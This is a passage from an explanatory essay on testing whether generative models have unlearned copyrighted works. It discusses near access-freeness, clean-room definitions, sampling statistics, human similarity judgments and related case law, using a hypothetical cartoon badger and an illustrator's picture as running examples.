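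A lower cut-off catches more badgers but also flags more ordinary animals in raincoats. The developer should choose the cut-off on one set of labelled pairs and measure both kinds of error on another. Liu and colleagues picked the cut-off with the best F1 for each method, which can inflate the results. The judge model should also not have been used in the unlearning. CopyJudge can rewrite prompts until its own score falls, and this lowered the average score for cartoon characters from 0.81 to 0.45. Some of that drop may reflect less copying, but some may come from copies that CopyJudge fails to recognise.

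## Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

The tests so far look for similarity between an output and a reference work. Because independent creation is not infringement, several computer scientists have instead compared the model with a hypothetical one that never had access to the work. This resembles retraining without the work, the strict standard for removal, but most of their definitions concern what a model produces, not what its parameters contain.

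### Near access-freeness

The first definition of this kind came from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Let $C$ be a copyrighted work and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model answers the prompt $x$ with the output $y$. Let $\text{safe}_C$ be a model trained without access to $C$. The first model is $k$-near access-free if, for every work, prompt and output,

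$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k.$$

No output can then be more than $2^k$ times as likely as it would be from a model that never saw the work. Write $V_C$ for the set of all outputs substantially similar to $C$. Adding up their probabilities gives

$$p(V_C \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(V_C \mid x).$$

Suppose a user asks for a work about a night crossing in a small boat, and a model without access to *The Night Ferry* would produce an infringing version of it with probability $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. If $k = 10$, the real model does so with probability at most $2^{10} \times 2^{-30} = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million. If $k = 30$, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies.

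The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the safe model's own probability. If the prompt describes every detail of *The Night Ferry*, even a model without access may produce something very close to it. Vyas and colleagues accept this and compare it to pasting a copyrighted text into a word processor. The probability is also hard to measure. If the developer generates 10,000 pictures with the safe model and finds no infringing one, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. Multiplied by $2^{10}$, that rate allows the real model to infringe 31 per cent of the time. The developer can't confirm a probability as small as $2^{-30}$ by counting pictures, and has to argue for it instead.

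Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half and train a model on each half. If *The Night Ferry* is in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. They give each output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose each half-model outputs a different memorised picture half the time, and the two otherwise agree. Each of these pictures has probability zero in the other model, so the combined model never produces either. Every other output becomes twice as likely as it was in the half-models, which means that $k = 1$.

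A more practical version, CP-$k$, draws outputs from a model trained on everything and rejects any that is more than $2^k$ times as likely under that model as under either half-model. Vyas and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, to which they added many copies of two pictures. With $k = 500$, CP-$k$ rejected 3.5 per cent of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted outputs resembled the two pictures. They estimate that a safe model would produce any one exact photograph with a probability of around $2^{-7680}$, so verbatim copying remains extremely unlikely even with a bound of $2^{500}$. The same $k$ would be useless for the badger, because he can appear in any pose and a safe model is much more likely to draw something substantially similar to him than to reproduce one photograph exactly.

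Recent papers extend this approach to language models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) pairs a safe model, trained only on permissively licensed text, with a stronger model that may have memorised copyrighted text, and applies the bound to the whole output. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) uses a simpler method, which draws $n$ candidates from the safe model and releases one of them, chosen by any rule. A text can be released only if it is among the candidates, so its probability is at most $n$ times its probability under the safe model, and $k = \log_2 n$. Choosing the best of 64 candidates gives $k = 6$ bits. The bound also covers works that a blocklist would miss because nobody had listed them.

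### The privacy objection

Near access-freeness is closely related to differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or deleting any one training item barely changes the probability of producing any particular model. The inequalities are the same as for $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. Near access-freeness is less strict than differential privacy because it limits only increases in probability and covers only outputs, so a model could store every training picture and still satisfy it, as long as it never output one.

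*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both definitions are too strict in some ways and too lenient in others to decide whether a model infringes. They are too strict because copyright lets people draw heavily on earlier works, and sometimes on protected expression, as when the rap group 2 Live Crew parodied Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A model that has to behave as if it had never seen the badger cannot parody him. Even a model that always produces the same wholly original picture can fail the test if the safe models seldom produce that picture.

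Training the safe model on text about the badger and letting it use him only in lawful ways may not solve the problem, because the final model has to stay close to every safe model at once. If the safe model for *The Night Ferry* was trained without any text about the badger, it will hardly ever produce a parody of him, so the final model cannot do so often either.

The definitions are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol made sixteen portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still reproduce Goldsmith's expression. The definitions would treat that model as "safe", so they would find no copying in another model that reproduced the same expression.

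Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees with most of this but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. Cohen also thinks a condition that is too lenient is worse than one that is too strict, because the strict one can still guarantee that a model doesn't infringe, even if it rules out some lawful outputs, while the lenient one guarantees nothing. That seems right for a developer who wants assurance, although the lost parodies should still lower the model's retention score.

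Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann make a more direct legal objection in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), which Cohen quotes. They argue that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. The developer's model was trained on *The Night Ferry*, so if it produces a near-copy, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that another model might have done the same. Near access-freeness can help only by making such outputs rare.

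### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen proves that the definition does not always make copies rare. The first proof uses a deliberately bad training procedure that stores each picture under a description of its ideas. Asked for a girl and a dog crossing water at night, the model returns *The Night Ferry*. Vyas and colleagues propose combining two half-models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and rescaling. Suppose both half-models use the bad procedure, but only one was trained on the picture. That one returns it with certainty, so every other output has probability zero. The other gives the picture a tiny probability, say $2^{-30}$. The smaller probability is then zero for everything except *The Night Ferry*, and rescaling raises that one to 1. This is consistent with their theorem because the method does not fix $k$ in advance, and for this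 prompt $k$ is 30, which makes the bound worthless.

The second proof applies even when $k$ is small for every prompt. The bound covers one output at a time, and each output can leak up to $k$ bits of the training data. In Cohen's example, the safe model only tosses fair coins. The real model slightly biases each toss according to one bit of its training set. A user who repeats every prompt often enough can work out the direction of each bias and reconstruct the entire set.

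Nobody would build a generator like this, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may work well in many ordinary settings. But Cohen also reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a variant of CP-$k$. When the prompt was a target picture's original caption, 0.40 per cent of outputs infringed, compared with 8.52 per cent for prompts written for the attack. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest output raised the success rates to 13.64 and 77.36 per cent respectively. The variant accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of fixing $k$, so the result is strong evidence against CP-$k$ but does not refute the theorem.

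### Blameless users and clean rooms

Anyone can make a model print a copyrighted text by including it in the prompt. Cohen's own definition therefore protects only "blameless" users, who do not cause the copying themselves. To identify them, Cohen borrows the clean room from software development, where programmers who have never seen a rival's code write a program from a description of what it does, much as Altai's did. The definition has three parts:

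1. For a copyrighted work $c$, delete every training item that stems from it, including derivative works, and train a model on what remains. This is the clean room.
2. A user is $\beta$-blameless if, for every such $c$, the work they would finish in the clean room has a probability of at most $\beta$ of being substantially similar to $c$, or to any copyrighted work from which nothing in the training set stems.
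3. A training procedure is $(\kappa, \beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user of the real model has a probability of at most $\kappa$ of finishing a work substantially similar to any copyrighted one.

The user can enter many prompts, edit the results and know the ideas behind a work, so this definition covers the situations in which near access-freeness fails.

The definition also classifies some users in a surprising way. Someone who describes the bent stripe and the misbuttoned raincoat in full would get a very similar badger in the clean room, so the definition blames them for the copy. Someone who types only the badger's name would not, because a model trained without any trace of him could not connect the name to his appearance. The definition treats this user as blameless, even if they wanted a copy, and requires the real model not to supply one.

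Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if the training set is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it stems from any one copyrighted work. A golden set can contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. If items in the set stem from $N$ copyrighted works, the guarantee is

$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\beta + N\delta.$$

In Cohen's example, $\varepsilon = 5$ and $N = 200{,}000$, so $\beta$ is multiplied by about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can keep $\beta$ to one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, and with a negligible $\delta$, the risk of copying is at most about 3 per cent. At one in a million, the formula gives no bound, although Cohen writes that this value would be enough for someone willing to accept a one-in-ten risk. The true risk should be lower than the formula's result,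 because the formula adds up the risks for all 200,000 works, including those that look nothing like what the user wants.

The proofs take two legal judgements as given: which works are substantially similar to a given work, and which of its contents are unprotected ideas. To show that clean training rules out the kind of copying in the earlier proofs, Cohen also assumes that people can express the same ideas in many dissimilar ways. This is plausible for the idea of a badger in a raincoat, but less so for the rules of a sweepstake.

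Cohen concedes that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. The developer has an easier task because its test prompts are fixed. If it can train a clean-room model, it can run the same prompts on that model and see which ones produce the badger even though the model never saw the work.

### How many bits the original saves

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, compare two works instead of two models. They ask how much shorter a description of the new work becomes when the old one is available. In their version of a lawsuit, the plaintiff writes the shortest computer program she can, $P$, that produces the defendant's work from the original. The defendant writes the shortest program he can, $R$, that produces it without the original's protected parts. Both programs get the background material free of charge, which includes the unprotected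 parts of both works and any relevant works in the public domain. The measure is

$$\text{derivation similarity} = \text{cost}(R) - \text{cost}(P),$$

where the cost of a program is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. The second term discourages programs that simply try every possibility.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it takes 5,000 bits to specify the charcoal badger without the studio's drawings, but only 4,800 with them, because $P$ can copy the bend in the stripe and the wrong button. The similarity is 200 bits. The motorway and the bad weather take the same number of bits with or without the drawings, so they cancel out.

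Scheffler and colleagues apply the measure to several decided cases. In *Feist*, the second telephone directory had 1,309 entries identical to ones in the first. The entries are facts, so both programs are given them and the difference is close to zero. It is also close to zero for the rewritten software in *Altai*, but only because Scheffler and colleagues adopt the court's finding that nothing protected in the two pieces of software was similar. The defendants won both cases, so neither shows how many bits would be too many. Scheffler and colleagues leave that cutoff to the courts.

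The measure is closely related to near access-freeness. If a model gives an output probability $2^{-20}$, specifying that output in effect takes 20 bits. If it would take 30 bits using a model without access, then access reduces the number by ten, and Vyas and colleagues point out that their $k$ corresponds to this reduction. But their safe model has no access to anything in *The Night Ferry*, including its ideas, which the defendant's program can still use. Scheffler and colleagues' comparison therefore includes filtration, if the two sides can agree on what is unprotected.

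Scheffler and colleagues' measure would be difficult to use on pictures. In the cases they discuss, the programs have to reproduce the defendant's work exactly, and a picture can take millions of bits. They warn that the measure becomes unreliable when both programs are long, so the studio would have to concede nearly everything and argue only about the stripe and the coat. No general method can find the shortest possible program, so the result would also depend partly on the skill of each side's programmers.

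### Testing for traces of a work

Few plaintiffs could retrain a generator, and most have no access to its training data. Man, Wei and Chen (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, therefore approximate the comparison by training the finished model a little further. Their method, D-Plus-Minus, has four steps:

1. Collect a few pictures of the target.
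2. Train one copy of the model towards these pictures and another copy away from them.
3. Use CLIP to measure how similar each copy's outputs are to the original model's, and adjust for the changes on unrelated prompts.
4. Turn the gap between the two copies into a score. A large gap suggests that the original model had already learned the target.

Man and colleagues tested this on 429 concepts, divided into faces, buildings and paintings. The average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86 across four generators. The AUC is roughly the chance that a target labelled as infringed gets a higher score than one labelled as not infringed, so the method ranks about one pair in six wrongly.

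They define infringement as a strong influence of a training item on the model's outputs, which is at most evidence of actual copying. Copyright does not protect people's faces, and the category they use for paintings is about style. By their definition, a model that had learned only free ideas from *The Night Ferry* could still infringe. The developer could use the method more modestly, to check whether the unlearned model relearns the badger much faster than it learns a newly invented character. If it does, the unlearning probably only suppressed him.

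Saha, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, start from the theory that a model's parameters can be a copy of a work. They turn the two things a plaintiff has to show, access and similarity, into games. In the access game, the defendant tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model with or without the works that share protected expression with the plaintiff's. The plaintiff inspects the model and guesses which. The model is protected if any method of guessing that seldom makes false accusations also seldom detects real access. In the similarity game, the plaintiff knows something about the work, such as its caption, and tries to reconstruct it from the model. Usefully, outsiders can audit a model against these definitions. If a developer promises that reconstruction succeeds at most 1 per cent of the time, a single attack that succeeds more often refutes the promise.

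Saha and colleagues prove that a model can be near access-free for any fixed $k$ above zero and still lose both games almost every time. They also trained Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on small collections, including pictures of Pokémon. Differentially private training made both kinds of attack much less successful, while CP-$k$ helped only marginally, even when it rejected more outputs. But CP-$k$ filters outputs and was never meant to hide what the parameters contain. At its strictest setting, $\varepsilon = 5$, differentially private training also lowered a quality score for the Pokémon pictures from 0.81 to 0.73.

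The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits the rate of correct accusations to about $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the rate of false ones. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and a false accusation rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 148 per cent, so it has no effect. These attacks mostly failed in the experiments, but a better one might succeed.

### Deciding what to leave out

None of these methods decides by itself which outputs are too similar to a protected work. Each needs legal judgements from outside.

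| Method | What it compares | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Near access-freeness | Probabilities of outputs, with and without access | Which outputs are substantially similar, and how large $k$ may be |
| Clean-room protection | A user's finished work, with and without access | Which works are substantially similar, and which training items stem from the original |
| Derivation similarity | Descriptions of the new work, with and without the original | Which parts are unprotected, and how many bits are too many |
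| D-Plus-Minus | A model before and after further training | Whether copyright protects what the model learned |
| Access and similarity games | Models trained with and without related works, and reconstructions of the original | Which works share protected expression, and which measure of distance and threshold to use |

Saha and colleagues used CLIP as one of their image distance measures, so their reconstruction test has the same weakness as the automated scores that skip filtration.

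The methods that need a model without access also require someone to find everything that has to be left out. If a work appears in $m$ items, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into $m + 1$ parts, so that at least one part is free of it. If *The Night Ferry* appeared in the training set three times, they would need four parts, which is manageable. But if the badger appeared in 5,000 film stills, posters and fan drawings, they would need 5,001 parts, each too small to train a good generator. They suggest grouping related items so that every image of the badger falls in the same part, but someone would still have to find those images, including the ones whose captions do not name him. Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden set large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible.

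Training the comparison model only on licensed data does not solve this problem, as CommonCanvas showed with Mickey Mouse. If the training data includes photographs of children in badger costumes, the comparison model can draw the studio's badger too, and the unlearned model will pass too easily. If the data excludes every badger in a coat, the unlearned model may fail for keeping ideas that anyone may use.

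This comparison is easier to make for *The Night Ferry* than for the badger, although the badger is the easier target when a developer unlearns a name. If the developer added the illustrator's pictures in a late stage of training, it could repeat that stage without *The Night Ferry* and give the retrained and unlearned models the same prompts. If the retrained model puts the boat, the lilac wash and the bare-paper moon in the same places as the picture does, and just as often as the unlearned model, the resemblance probably comes from the prompts or from her other pictures. If the unlearned model does so much more often, it has probably kept something from *The Night Ferry*, and the developer still has to compare those outputs with the picture.

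## From single comparisons to a verdict on a whole model

American federal courts applied the substantial similarity test in roughly 3,000 opinions between 1978 and 2020. This estimate is based on *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (Asay, 2022), which analysed a random sample of 1,005 opinions, about a third of the relevant opinions in the legal database Westlaw. A developer who generates 3,000 pictures to test one unlearned model therefore needs to make about as many comparisons as those courts published opinions in four decades.

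A court compares particular works after somebody has complained about them, and its decision covers only those works, whereas the developer wants to know how the generator will respond to requests it has not yet received. Bogen and colleagues contrast generators with older classifiers, which pick an answer such as "cat" or "dog" from a fixed list. Nobody can list everything a generator might draw, so the developer has to take a sample and infer the rest. The value of that inference depends on the reference works, the prompts, the number of samples, the threshold and the lawful outputs that unlearning must preserve.

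### Reference works and prompts

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff picks the reference work after seeing the defendant's, but the developer has to pick before it knows which output will resemble which work. Comparing 3,000 outputs with all 400 scans of the illustrator's pictures takes 1.2 million comparisons. If a judge model wrongly flags one lawful pair in a thousand and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of lawful outputs against at least one picture, since $1 - 0.999^{400} \approx 0.33$. Real errors probably cluster on certain pictures, which would lower this figure, but the developer should still measure the error rate per output against the whole reference set, not per pair.

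The badger is easier here too, because one list of his protected traits can replace most of the studio's drawings. Each output then needs only one check. The developer still needs some drawings, because the list may omit a trait or describe it badly.

A random sample of users' prompts would represent ordinary use, but if one prompt in 2,000 concerns the badger, a sample of 3,000 will contain only one or two of them. The test would then mostly measure how the generator handles unrelated requests. The developer should therefore use several sets of prompts, such as requests that name him, requests that describe him without the name, and requests for similar subjects where he might appear even though the user didn't ask for him. Each set needs its own result, because if the developer pools them, a thousand harmless woodland scenes can hide a high failure rate among the requests that name him.

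### What 3,000 clean pictures prove

Suppose that none of 3,000 pictures infringes. If the true rate of infringing outputs is $p$ and the pictures are independent draws, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

If the rate were any higher, at least one infringing picture would have appeared more than 95 per cent of the time. But a popular generator makes so many pictures that even a low rate can allow many infringing ones. A rate of 0.1 per cent allows up to 10,000 in 10 million. To lower that limit to ten in 10 million, the developer would need about three million clean samples.

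This calculation assumes that somebody recognises every infringing picture. A judge model that catches only 80 per cent of them detects infringement at a rate of $0.8p$, so a clean result limits $0.8p$ to 0.1 per cent. The bound on $p$ rises to $0.1\% / 0.8 = 0.125\%$, or 12,500 pictures in 10 million. The 80 per cent is also an estimate. If it comes from a trial in which the judge model caught 24 of 30 infringing pictures, the true share could be as low as about 63 per cent, which would raise the bound to 0.16 per cent. The correction also assumes that the trial pictures resemble the copies this generator would make. If the judge model catches cartoon badgers but misses charcoal ones, a clean result is no evidence that the generator doesn't make infringing charcoal badgers.

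False alarms are easier to notice than missed copies. A judge model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful outputs will flag about 150 of 3,000 pictures from a generator that never infringes. The developer cannot correct for this by subtracting 150 from the total, because the number of false alarms varies by chance, usually between about 127 and 173. A total of 165 could therefore include fifteen real copies or none. People have to check the flagged pictures. They can check 150, but a test with three million samples would give them about 150,000. If they confirm that one of the 3,000 pictures infringes, the upper bound on the infringement rate rises to about 0.16 per cent, and if they confirm two, it rises to about 0.21 per cent, before any correction for missed copies.

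Generating many pictures from a few prompts takes less work than writing more prompts, but it makes the test weaker. Suppose one prompt in a hundred of this kind reliably produces the badger, and the developer runs 300 prompts ten times each. The chance that none of the 300 is such a prompt is about 5 per cent, so a clean result can only rule out a share of such prompts above about 1 per cent. The extra pictures help to catch prompts that produce him now and then, but not prompts that the developer never tried. The developer would do better to run 3,000 different prompts once each.

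Repeating the test until a model passes also weakens the result. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer tests twenty such models, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developer should therefore report every attempt, including failures.

The bound holds only for requests from the same pool as the test prompts, in the same proportions, however large the sample. If every test prompt contains the badger's name, the result does not cover users who describe his crooked stripe instead. It also does not cover a user who keeps rephrasing a request until the badger appears, because that user is not drawing prompts at random. Suppressed content can also return under conditions that the test did not include.

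### What changes a human verdict

The developer needs one threshold for when a single picture counts as a failure and another for how many failures the model may produce. The first threshold is supposed to follow what judges and jurors would decide, so it matters how they decide.

Asay had at least two people code each opinion in his sample. Courts had no dominant test for whether the defendant had taken too much. They used the ordinary observer test in 28 per cent of the opinions that decided this question and the extrinsic and intrinsic tests in 24 per cent. Almost as many opinions did not clearly apply any test. Only 11 per cent used abstraction, filtration and comparison, the procedure that some judge models imitate.

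Plaintiffs won on this question about half the time overall, but 67 per cent of the time when the court discussed no limits on copyright, such as the rule that ideas are not protected, and 35 per cent when it discussed at least one. Asay points out that judges may discuss these limits mainly when the limits help the defendant, so the discussion may not cause the difference. His sample also leaves out many disputes, because judges seldom write an opinion when a case settles or ends in a jury verdict. He also counts a plaintiff as winning whenever the court refuses to dismiss the claim. Still, the figures suggest that a developer should put more effort into its list of unprotected elements than into choosing which court's test to name.

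These opinions come from judges, although the tests usually refer to an ordinary person. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia argue that in practice there is "nothing ordinary about the determination of infringement". Ratings by people who are not lawyers pose another difficulty, because they can depend on whether the raters are told that copying occurred. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) showed eight pairs of images to 152 people recruited online and asked them to rate similarity from 1 to 7, based only on the works. The average rating was 4.28 among those told that the later work's creator had not known the earlier one, and 4.61 among those told that the creator had copied it.

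The effect was uneven. Two pairs of rugs showed a significant difference on their own, and without them the overall result was only marginally significant. Both groups rated a pair labelled "New Yorker" below the midpoint of the scale, at 3.64 and 3.85. This pair is presumably Steinberg's cover and the *Moscow on the Hudson* poster. If so, Judge Stanton found infringement without a trial, but a developer who treated only scores above 4 as failures would have let Columbia's poster pass. However, participants were asked to rate similarity, not to judge whether it was substantial.

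In another experiment, Balganesh and colleagues explained to 493 people how a finding of similarity leads to liability, and told them that one photograph was a copy of another. Some learned that the original photographer had spent two months preparing the shot, and others that it had taken ten minutes. In the two-month group, the average rating on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.21, and 29 per cent of people gave a 9 or 10. In the ten-minute group, the average was 6.71, and 20 per cent gave a 9 or 10. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist* that copyright law does not reward effort, so the preparation time should have made no difference. Telling people that sales of the original had fallen by more than 60 per cent had no detectable effect, but only 141 people took part in that comparison.

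Balganesh and colleagues offer two explanations, that people who know a picture is a copy may look harder for similarities, or that they may want to punish the copyist. Either could affect a developer's panel. If its members know that the illustrator spent three months on *The Night Ferry* and that the generator's makers used it without asking, they will probably rate the outputs as more similar to it.

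Hiding this information makes the ratings more consistent, but it also makes the panel less like a jury, which has usually heard evidence of copying before it compares the works. A blind panel may therefore be more lenient. The developer can allow for this with a stricter threshold. The developer should also mix in pictures from the original generator and from human artists, with the same instructions for all of them, to see how the panel rates known copies and independent work.

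Jamie Lund's 2011 music experiment shows how surface features can decide the result. A composition and a recording of it have separate copyrights, and the composition's copyright does not cover tempo, style or choice of instruments. Lund played people two pairs of songs from real lawsuits and asked about the compositions. For each pair, one group heard the songs performed similarly and the other heard them performed differently. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review work they like, 86 per cent of the people who heard similar performances of one pair thought the songs substantially similar, while 85 per cent of those who heard different performances thought they were not. The result for the other pair was weaker, perhaps because of the order of the songs or how similar they were to begin with.

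Copyright can protect a picture's medium and colours as part of an arrangement, so they are not quite like a musical performance. But a panel could make the same mistake and reject the fox on a bicycle just because it shares *The Night Ferry*'s pale washes.

Expert advice may help, depending on who gives it. *Do Experts Matter?* describes a simulated music trial in which experts for the opposing sides had little or no effect on jurors, but an expert appointed by the court had a significant effect on people without musical training. This is a reason for developers to give every evaluator one agreed list of protected elements, instead of separate lists from the studio and the developer. Evaluators should answer questions about that list ("Does the stripe bend over the left eye?") before they give an overall impression.

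A developer could also test its evaluators on cases that courts have already decided. Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020) compared the judgements of 20 listeners with the court decisions in 17 music cases. Asay's figures are a reason for some caution in treating court decisions as the correct answers, since the outcome may depend partly on which limits a judge chose to discuss.

### Lawful outputs that must survive

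The criterion also needs a list of lawful outputs, and a test that they survive the unlearning. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, built a test of this kind, called CoTaEval. They start with a blocklist of news articles and book passages that a language model should not reproduce. The test then has three parts:

1. The model receives the opening words of a blocklisted text and continues it. Eight measures compare the continuation with the original.
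2. The model answers questions about facts in the blocklisted articles and summarises the blocklisted book passages.
3. The model takes two standard tests of general ability.

This test includes questions about facts, which makes it closer to copyright law than a test that requires the model to forget everything about a text. If an article mentions that Barack Obama was the 44th president, the model should not reproduce the article but should still be able to state the fact. None of the methods Wei and colleagues tried did well on every measure. The unlearning methods reduced copying but significantly damaged the model's knowledge of facts in the blocklisted texts, which would not necessarily be a fault if the goal were removal.

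The summaries are harder to classify. CoTaEval treats a good summary of a blocklisted passage as something to preserve. But Judge Stein thought a jury could find ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* infringing, so CoTaEval might reward a model for the kind of output OpenAI was sued over. A detailed retelling of the plot of Harry Potter may not be safe, although a short statement of who his parents are is. Lawyers therefore have to review the lists of both lawful and forbidden outputs.

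For the badger, the list should include ordinary badgers, other animals in yellow raincoats and other cartoon animals. The sample has to be large enough to detect damage. Suppose 90 per cent of the original generator's pictures match the prompt, compared with 88 per cent of the unlearned one's. With 1,000 pictures from each, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to nearly 5 percentage points. With only ten pictures per subject, as in the tests by Moon and colleagues, the margin of error for any one subject is more than 25 points.

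False alarms also matter if the developer uses the judge model to filter outputs before users see them. A filter that wrongly blocks 5 per cent of lawful pictures would block about 500,000 in every 10 million. The developer should test the generator together with its filter, checking both for infringing outputs that get through and for lawful ones that are blocked.

### A sample criterion for the badger

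The developer could write the following criterion for the United States. It uses the extrinsic comparison alone, since *Sedlik* is still pending.

1. **Claim.** The generator, including its filters, no longer draws the studio's badger under the conditions below. This is a claim about suppression only.
2. **Reference.** The reference is a list of his protected traits, which a copyright lawyer has approved, with twenty studio drawings that show his different appearances. Evaluators disregard ordinary badger anatomy, raincoats in general and the colour yellow.
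3. **Prompts.** There are 3,000 prompts that name him, 3,000 that describe him without his name, and 3,000 for other badgers and other animals in raincoats. Someone who did not work on the unlearning writes them after the developer has stopped changing the model. Each prompt produces one picture.
4. **Failing picture.** A picture fails if it shows both the bent stripe and the misbuttoned raincoat, or one of them on a figure that otherwise matches the drawings. Medium and mood make no difference. Evaluators note possible parodies but still count them as failures.
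5. **Evaluation.** A judge model screens every picture. In an earlier trial, it must have caught at least 190 of 200 known copies from similar prompts. Two lawyers, who do not know which model made a picture, review everything it flags, and a third settles disagreements.
6. **Passing score.** The lawyers confirm no failing picture in any of the three sets.
7. **Lawful outputs.** The original and unlearned generators each draw 1,000 subjects from the lawful list. The unlearned generator's success rate may be at most 5 percentage points lower, even at the unfavourable end of the 95 per cent interval.
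8. **Reporting.** The developer reports every attempt and repeats the test after any change to the model or its filters.

A pass would put an upper limit of about 0.11 per cent on the rate of failing pictures in each set, after allowing for copies that the judge model misses. Two evaluators could apply the criterion and usually agree, because they can see a bent stripe or a wrong button.

The prompts that describe him are the hardest to pass, because even a clean-room model might fail them. The developer could leave such prompts out, but then its claim should not cover them. If the developer keeps them, the model will probably need an output filter to pass.

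### An attempt for the illustrator's style

The same outline for the illustrator might begin like this:

1. **Claim.** The generator no longer draws in her style.
2. **Reference.** The reference is a list of traits that her 400 pictures share, namely scratchy ink, pale washes and tiny figures under a huge sky.
3. **Prompts.** There are 3,000 prompts with her name, 3,000 that describe her style without it, and 3,000 for other pictures in ink and watercolour.
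4. **Failing picture.** A picture fails if it has all three traits.
5. **Lawful outputs.** The generator must still produce whatever copyright leaves free.

Unlike the prompts, the list of traits is a problem, because a lawyer who reviewed it as strictly as the badger's list would cross out every item and leave only the combination of traits. Sobel and Buccafusco disagree about whether copyright protects that combination when it is applied to a new subject.

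The last two items then contradict each other, and no generator can satisfy both. The fox on a bicycle has all three traits, so it counts as a failure. On Buccafusco's view it is also lawful, so the generator must still be able to draw it. Testing a larger sample would not resolve this conflict.

The developer could replace the list with human judgement and fail any picture that people would take for the illustrator's work. But in Gandikota and colleagues' experiment, the original generator's imitations scored hardly higher than real pictures by similar artists. A threshold strict enough to fail most of the imitations would also fail many pictures by artists who had only painted their own work.

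The criterion is usable if it is split into parts. The legal part would cover particular pictures, starting with those that occur most often in the training set. For *The Night Ferry*, an output fails if it reproduces, in any medium, the arrangement of boat, wash and moon, or the girl in the knitted hat with her three-legged dog. The developer can use the same sampling and the same kind of review as for the badger, but has to write a separate list for each picture.

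The other part would be a promise to the illustrator that, when a prompt contains her name, a blind panel will find the outputs no closer to her work, on average, than pictures by comparable human illustrators. She and the developer can agree on the margin and the comparison artists. Copyright law specifies neither, so the developer should report this result separately, as evidence that it has kept its promise.

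## What passing such a test would settle in court

Suppose the unlearned generator passes the test because the lawyers find no copy of the badger in the 9,000 pictures it has drawn. The studio can still sue, because the developer copied the studio's films to train the generator and earlier versions drew the badger for anyone who asked. The table lists the main complaints the studio could make and how far a pass answers them.

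| Complaint | What a pass contributes |
|---|---|
| The developer copied the films to train the generator | No direct answer, though clean outputs can support a fair use defence |
| The parameters contain a copy of the badger | Weak evidence against it, because suppression can leave a copy in place |
| The generator has already drawn him | Nothing |
| The generator will draw him again | Direct evidence against it, under the conditions tested |
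| The developer encourages users to infringe | Some evidence of its intentions |
| The generator's lawful pictures compete with the studio's | Nothing |

### Whether unlearning can cure earlier copying

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that changing a finished model cannot undo unlawful copying. In their view, the developer infringes when it saves an unlicensed work to its server, and later changes to the model don't reverse that, just as returning stolen goods doesn't undo the theft. Even if unlearning were perfect, so that the altered model gave every output the same probability as a model retrained without the work, they argue that the developer would remain liable for the original copies. By the same reasoning, retraining the generator from scratch would not cure infringement in the first training run either.

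A developer whose model passes such a test could still be liable outside copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that limited a telephone database to consumer use, although copyright did not protect the listings. If the developer took the illustrator's pictures from a website whose terms forbid automated collection, the site's owner might have a contract claim regardless of how similar the outputs are to the pictures.

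Utsunomiya and colleagues want courts to be able to take away the profits from unlawful training and sometimes the model itself, because a developer who only deletes the data keeps its head start over competitors. Their precedent for taking away a model is weak. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete algorithms developed with its users' photographs, but it did so in settling a consumer protection complaint.

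The best reply is that training may not infringe, in which case unlearning has no infringement to cure. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that training without permission infringes, whereas American developers say it is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that defence for language models, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite *Bartz* because Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, but the same order held that the training itself was fair use. Anthropic later settled the claim over the library.

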